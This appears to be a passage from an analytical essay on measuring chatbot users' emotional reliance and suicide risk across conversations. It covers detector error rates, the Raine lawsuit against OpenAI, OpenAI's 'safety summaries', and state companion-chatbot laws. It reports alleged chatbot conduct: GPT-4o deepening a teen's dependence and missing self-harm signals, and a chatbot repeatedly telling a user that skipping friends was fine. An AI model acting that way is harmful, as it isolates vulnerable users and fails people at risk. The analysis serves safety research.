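|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,485 | 15 | 1,500 |
| No heightened attachment | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Of the 11,470 people it flags, 1,485 (13%) have the problem, so about seven flags in eight are wrong. For half the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.85%.

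OpenAI makes the same argument in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It doesn't publish its detector's error rates, and warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially. The raw results in this example would put the rate at 1.15%, nearly eight times too high. A developer that knows its error rates can correct for this:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

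Here $f$ is the share of users flagged and $\hat{p}$ is the corrected estimate. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the detector's measured specificity. If the developer believed the specificity was 99% when it was really 98.9%, its estimate would be 0.25% instead of 0.15%, which is two thirds too high.

The calculation gets harder when a detector classifies messages but the developer counts users. Suppose it wrongly flags only one message in 10,000, and each user sends 100 messages a week. About 1% of unaffected users will get at least one false flag each week, which is equivalent to the 99% specificity in the table. If the errors were random, requiring two flagged messages would reduce that to about 50 unaffected users in a million. But many errors aren't random, and a novelist writing love scenes with a chatbot could set off the detector every evening.

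Published detector scores can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that precision would be lower in real use. Claims that the AI alone could meet the user's needs appeared in 16 of 12,726 user messages. A detector that found 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would meet the researchers' standard for satisfactory performance on the test sets, where 82% of its flags would be right. In the full collection, only about 2% of its flags would be right.

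In the delusion study, two researchers checked every message that their language model had labelled as containing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labels for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The logs came from people who had reported serious harm. In a random sample of chats, a smaller share of the model's labels would very probably be correct, because true cases are rarer there.

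A second test can make up for a weak first one. If a separate test that was also 99% sensitive and 99% specific examined the people flagged in the table, about 94% of those it confirmed would have the problem, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. Two language models reading the same chats will often be wrong about the same people, so asking the person a question would probably add more than a third reading of the text.

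In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a layered check on a sample of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, from users who had agreed to share them. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model searched the sample for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed cases that Ash's own safety detector had missed. They found three mentions of self-harm where the user had not been given crisis resources, but no such cases involving suicide risk.

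This result is reassuring about crises, but it has limits. The psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged, so nobody would have noticed a case that both automated systems missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore describe their failure rate as a lower bound. For the second half of the sample, they also raised the threshold for review from one flagged run to three out of four.

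They point out that Ash did much worse on published test sets than in real use, but the two measured different things. The tests used Ash's language model without its separate safety detector and graded whether it gave harmful or overly direct answers, while the real-use measurement counted failures to offer crisis resources.

### Who can look

Developers have the best records, but their own privacy rules limit how they can use them. Sharma and colleagues couldn't link a person's conversations, and they had to use rated chats to study trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. These protections are reasonable, but they also prevent researchers from measuring slow changes in one person. A developer could link chats internally and publish only totals, though it would still be following individuals through their most private conversations.

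Outside researchers depend on volunteers. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' data, 167 of 303 people agreed to donate their chats. Those who refused may have had more to hide, or less interest in the subject. The delusion study has the opposite bias, because people came forward after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI has looked at whether outsiders could run replay tests on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. People got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. Their consent is unusually clear, but people who know that strangers will read their chats are unlikely to discuss something like a failing marriage. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about controlled trials, where participants know that researchers are recording them and may talk differently.

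Nguyen and colleagues also note that donated conversations contain details about partners and relatives who never consented. They worry that a company could keep lists of emotionally dependent users and use the lists to increase engagement. A detector that finds lonely people is as useful to a marketing department as to a safety team, so it matters who in the company can see the results.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* proposes that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no known harm. The borderline cases would begin to supply the missing comparison group, since researchers can't learn which signs predict harm by studying only harmful cases. Companies would still need a way to learn about the harm, because users who have drifted away from friends seldom report this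 to the company.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest studying displacement by combining records of when people use a chatbot with their own accounts of their lives. A count would show that Daniel went from three evenings a week with the chatbot to seven, without anyone reading his messages. The same count would also pick out the invented man recovering from an operation, who may have been better off with the chatbot. A researcher would have to ask each man how often he had seen other people that month and how often he would have liked to.

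## Judging a reply in the light of earlier conversations

A developer can grade one reply at a time and still take earlier chats into account by giving the model and the grader some information about what the same person wrote before. A grader with the full history could in principle apply any rule to the latest reply, but full histories are long and very private, so in practice the model and the grader get a summary.

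Let $H$ be a user's earlier conversations and $s(H)$ a summary of them. The grade of a reply $r$ in the current thread $h$ becomes $g(s(H), h, r)$. The grader can't distinguish two histories that produce the same summary, so the method can detect a pattern only if the summary preserves it.

### The flags in the Raine case

The best-known argument for connecting a person's messages comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine was the 16-year-old Californian, mentioned earlier, who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for self-harm content, and that the company never acted on the pattern. They present these counts as a record of what the software found:

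| | Alleged figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | over 20 |
| Average use per day, March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

If these figures are right, a rule that reacted only to single messages above 90% would have triggered 23 times in about seven months, while a rule that reacted to ten flags in a week would have detected the rise before the end of April.

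The lawyers also allege that Adam went from "a few dozen chats per day" in January, apparently meaning messages, to more than 300 a day by April. On those figures, the software flagged roughly 1% of messages both in the winter and in April, so anyone watching only that share would have seen almost no change while the weekly number of flagged messages rose about eightfold.

The complaint alleges that the last photo Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although there had been 42 earlier discussions of the method it showed.

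ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had turned on by default, allegedly stored Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o used such details to make its replies more personal, but OpenAI had programmed it to assume innocent intent each time, so the details would not have made it more careful.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help ignored him, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It blamed "misuse" of the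 product, LexisNexis reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The families suing OpenAI over such deaths were still in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

Both sides therefore rely on the whole history of conversations. A model with a record of having already sent the same boy to a crisis line fifty times might have tried something else.

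### OpenAI's safety summaries

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was researching safeguards that would hold from one chat to the next. It described the result in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May. The company calls its notes on earlier chats "safety summaries", and they work like this:

1. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about a sign of serious risk in a conversation.
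2. OpenAI keeps the note for a "limited time". It doesn't give the length, but psychiatrists and psychologists advised on it.
3. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only if it bears on a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT then replies more cautiously, for example by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer.

Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask when a certain office building closes. The question is harmless by itself. A grader who saw only Thursday's chat would pass a reply that gave the time, but a grader who had also seen Monday's message should fail it.

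OpenAI reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The first row probably reflects new policies and training more than the summaries, since the model can read the earlier part of a single thread without a summary.

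These appear to be relative gains, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind them. A 39% gain could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate across conversations was at most $1/1.39$, or 72%, for self-harm and at most 66% for harm to others. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these limits would be even lower. Before the update, ChatGPT therefore failed to give the intended reply in more than a quarter of the self-harm cases and more than a third of the others. The cases were deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary conversations were surely much lower.

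OpenAI also had the summaries themselves rated, in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because if a woman asks how to help a suicidal friend and the summary attributes the suicidal thoughts to her, ChatGPT may treat her as the one at risk until the summary expires. The ratings cover only summaries that were written, so they don't measure how often the software failed to write one when it should have.

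In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms. But a wrong note that affected one user in a thousand would hardly change an average over ordinary conversations.

### Cases where no single message reveals intent

In September 2026 OpenAI reported tests of GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message. It ran the same prompts with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported that the safeguard brought significant gains on every test set. This is a good design because it shows how much the extra context adds to what the model can work out from the current conversation alone.

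These tests improve on grading isolated messages, but the pattern they look for is in the user's messages. The user has a hidden intent, and whether the reply is right depends on it. When acceptable replies add up to harm, much of the pattern is in what the chatbot wrote, and the user may have no hidden intent, as was the case with Daniel and GPT-6 Astra.

The same system card includes a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits than for adults. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't describe the test as using earlier chats.

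### What a note about reliance would record

OpenAI's safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity but doesn't mention emotional reliance.

Extending them would take a different kind of note. For Daniel, a useful one might read: "In week 1, he said he wanted to keep going to the Thursday quiz and calling his sister on Sundays. He has since asked seven times about skipping the quiz, and each time the chatbot said that one night was fine. He now chats seven evenings a week, up from three." A grader with this note could fail an eighth reply saying that one night was fine, and pass a reply that reminded Daniel of what he had said in week 1.

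That note records what the user disclosed and what the chatbot advised. It also records how often he visits, which does not appear in any message. The note has to last, because if notes expired after four weeks, the grader would see at most four of the earlier requests and would not see the aim he stated in week 1.

It would also need to begin earlier. OpenAI's software writes a safety summary when there is a sign of serious risk, and none of Daniel's chats contained such a sign. To know in week 12 that his habits had changed, a developer would need notes from week 1, when nothing set him apart from other new users.

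That makes the loss of privacy much greater. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 0.15% of them show heightened attachment, as the company estimated in 2025, it would have to keep notes on about 670 people for each one it hoped to help. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's conversations with AI may be among their most sensitive records, and that the company's principles of safety and privacy conflict. In August 2025 OpenAI was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. An internal note intrudes less than a police visit, but the danger here is also much less urgent.

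Asking users for permission would remove most of this objection. They could turn the reminder on, read the notes and delete them. Some of the people who needed it most would never turn it on, but asking is probably still worth it.

Then there are false alarms. In the earlier example of a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 1,485 flags were right and 9,985 were wrong. If helping a correctly flagged person is worth $B$ and bothering a wrongly flagged one costs $C$, acting on the flags is worthwhile only if

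$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{9985}{1485} \approx 6.7$$

A single friendly question about the quiz takes a wrongly flagged person a few seconds to answer, so it could easily be justified. Notifying someone else is harder to justify. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. A few mistaken alerts may be tolerable for suicide risk, but for reliance, nearly seven wrong alerts for every right one would embarrass many people who had done nothing unusual except chat every evening. The value of $B$ is also a guess until someone tests whether questions like the one about the quiz lead people back to their friends.

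The memory that makes these checks possible may also make the problem worse. Writing for OpenAI, O'Leary (2026) argues in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory of earlier chats helps to "recognize concerning patterns". The Raine family alleges that memory deepened their son's dependence. Both claims are plausible, since a chatbot that remembers the names of Daniel's teammates can more easily ask about them and is also better company. A developer could limit this risk by giving the chatting model the notes only when a rule requires it, as OpenAI does with safety summaries.

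### Break reminders and time limits

A clock can measure how long someone has used a chatbot without anyone reading the messages. OpenAI's reminders in very long sessions work this way, as do the reminders that several American states now require.

California's SB 243 is already in force. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, when a company knows a user is a minor, its companion chatbot must remind them at least every three hours of continuing conversation that they should take a break and that it isn't human.

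By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in California, New York and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often a chatbot must remind people that they are talking to AI:

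| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Such a reminder need not suggest taking a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that Washington's hourly notice to minors doesn't, whereas California's and Oregon's do.

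These rules do little about change over months, because they time only one stretch of conversation at a time. Daniel's 25 replies an evening would probably never take three hours, so even in a state whose rules cover adults, he could chat every night for a year without a reminder. Someone who used ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day, as Adam allegedly did, would get one reminder a day at most, and none if he spread the time over several sittings. A weekly message saying how many evenings the user had spent chatting, and how that number had changed since the first month, would address the problem better and use only data the software already has.

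California has since gone further for minors. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine. It imposes time limits on minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It amends the same section of the state code as SB 243 and adds a new chapter (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). OpenAI supported it. A time limit addresses displacement more directly than a reminder does because it caps the hours that chatting can take from time with other people, though a teenager can spend the freed hours on another app.

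Other states regulate what the chatbot writes. Colorado's law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a minor "a response that simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". This rule applies to single replies, but the state's proposed guidance would also consider whether the company tests and monitors its product, which could allow for looking at longer periods.

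Oregon comes closer to judging a reply by what came before it. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company there must provide "additional intervention", guided by clinical expertise, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has offered crisis resources. A second identical referral might therefore not be enough, even if it would be a good first reply. To apply that rule to someone who opens a new chat each night, the software would need a record of the previous night's referral.
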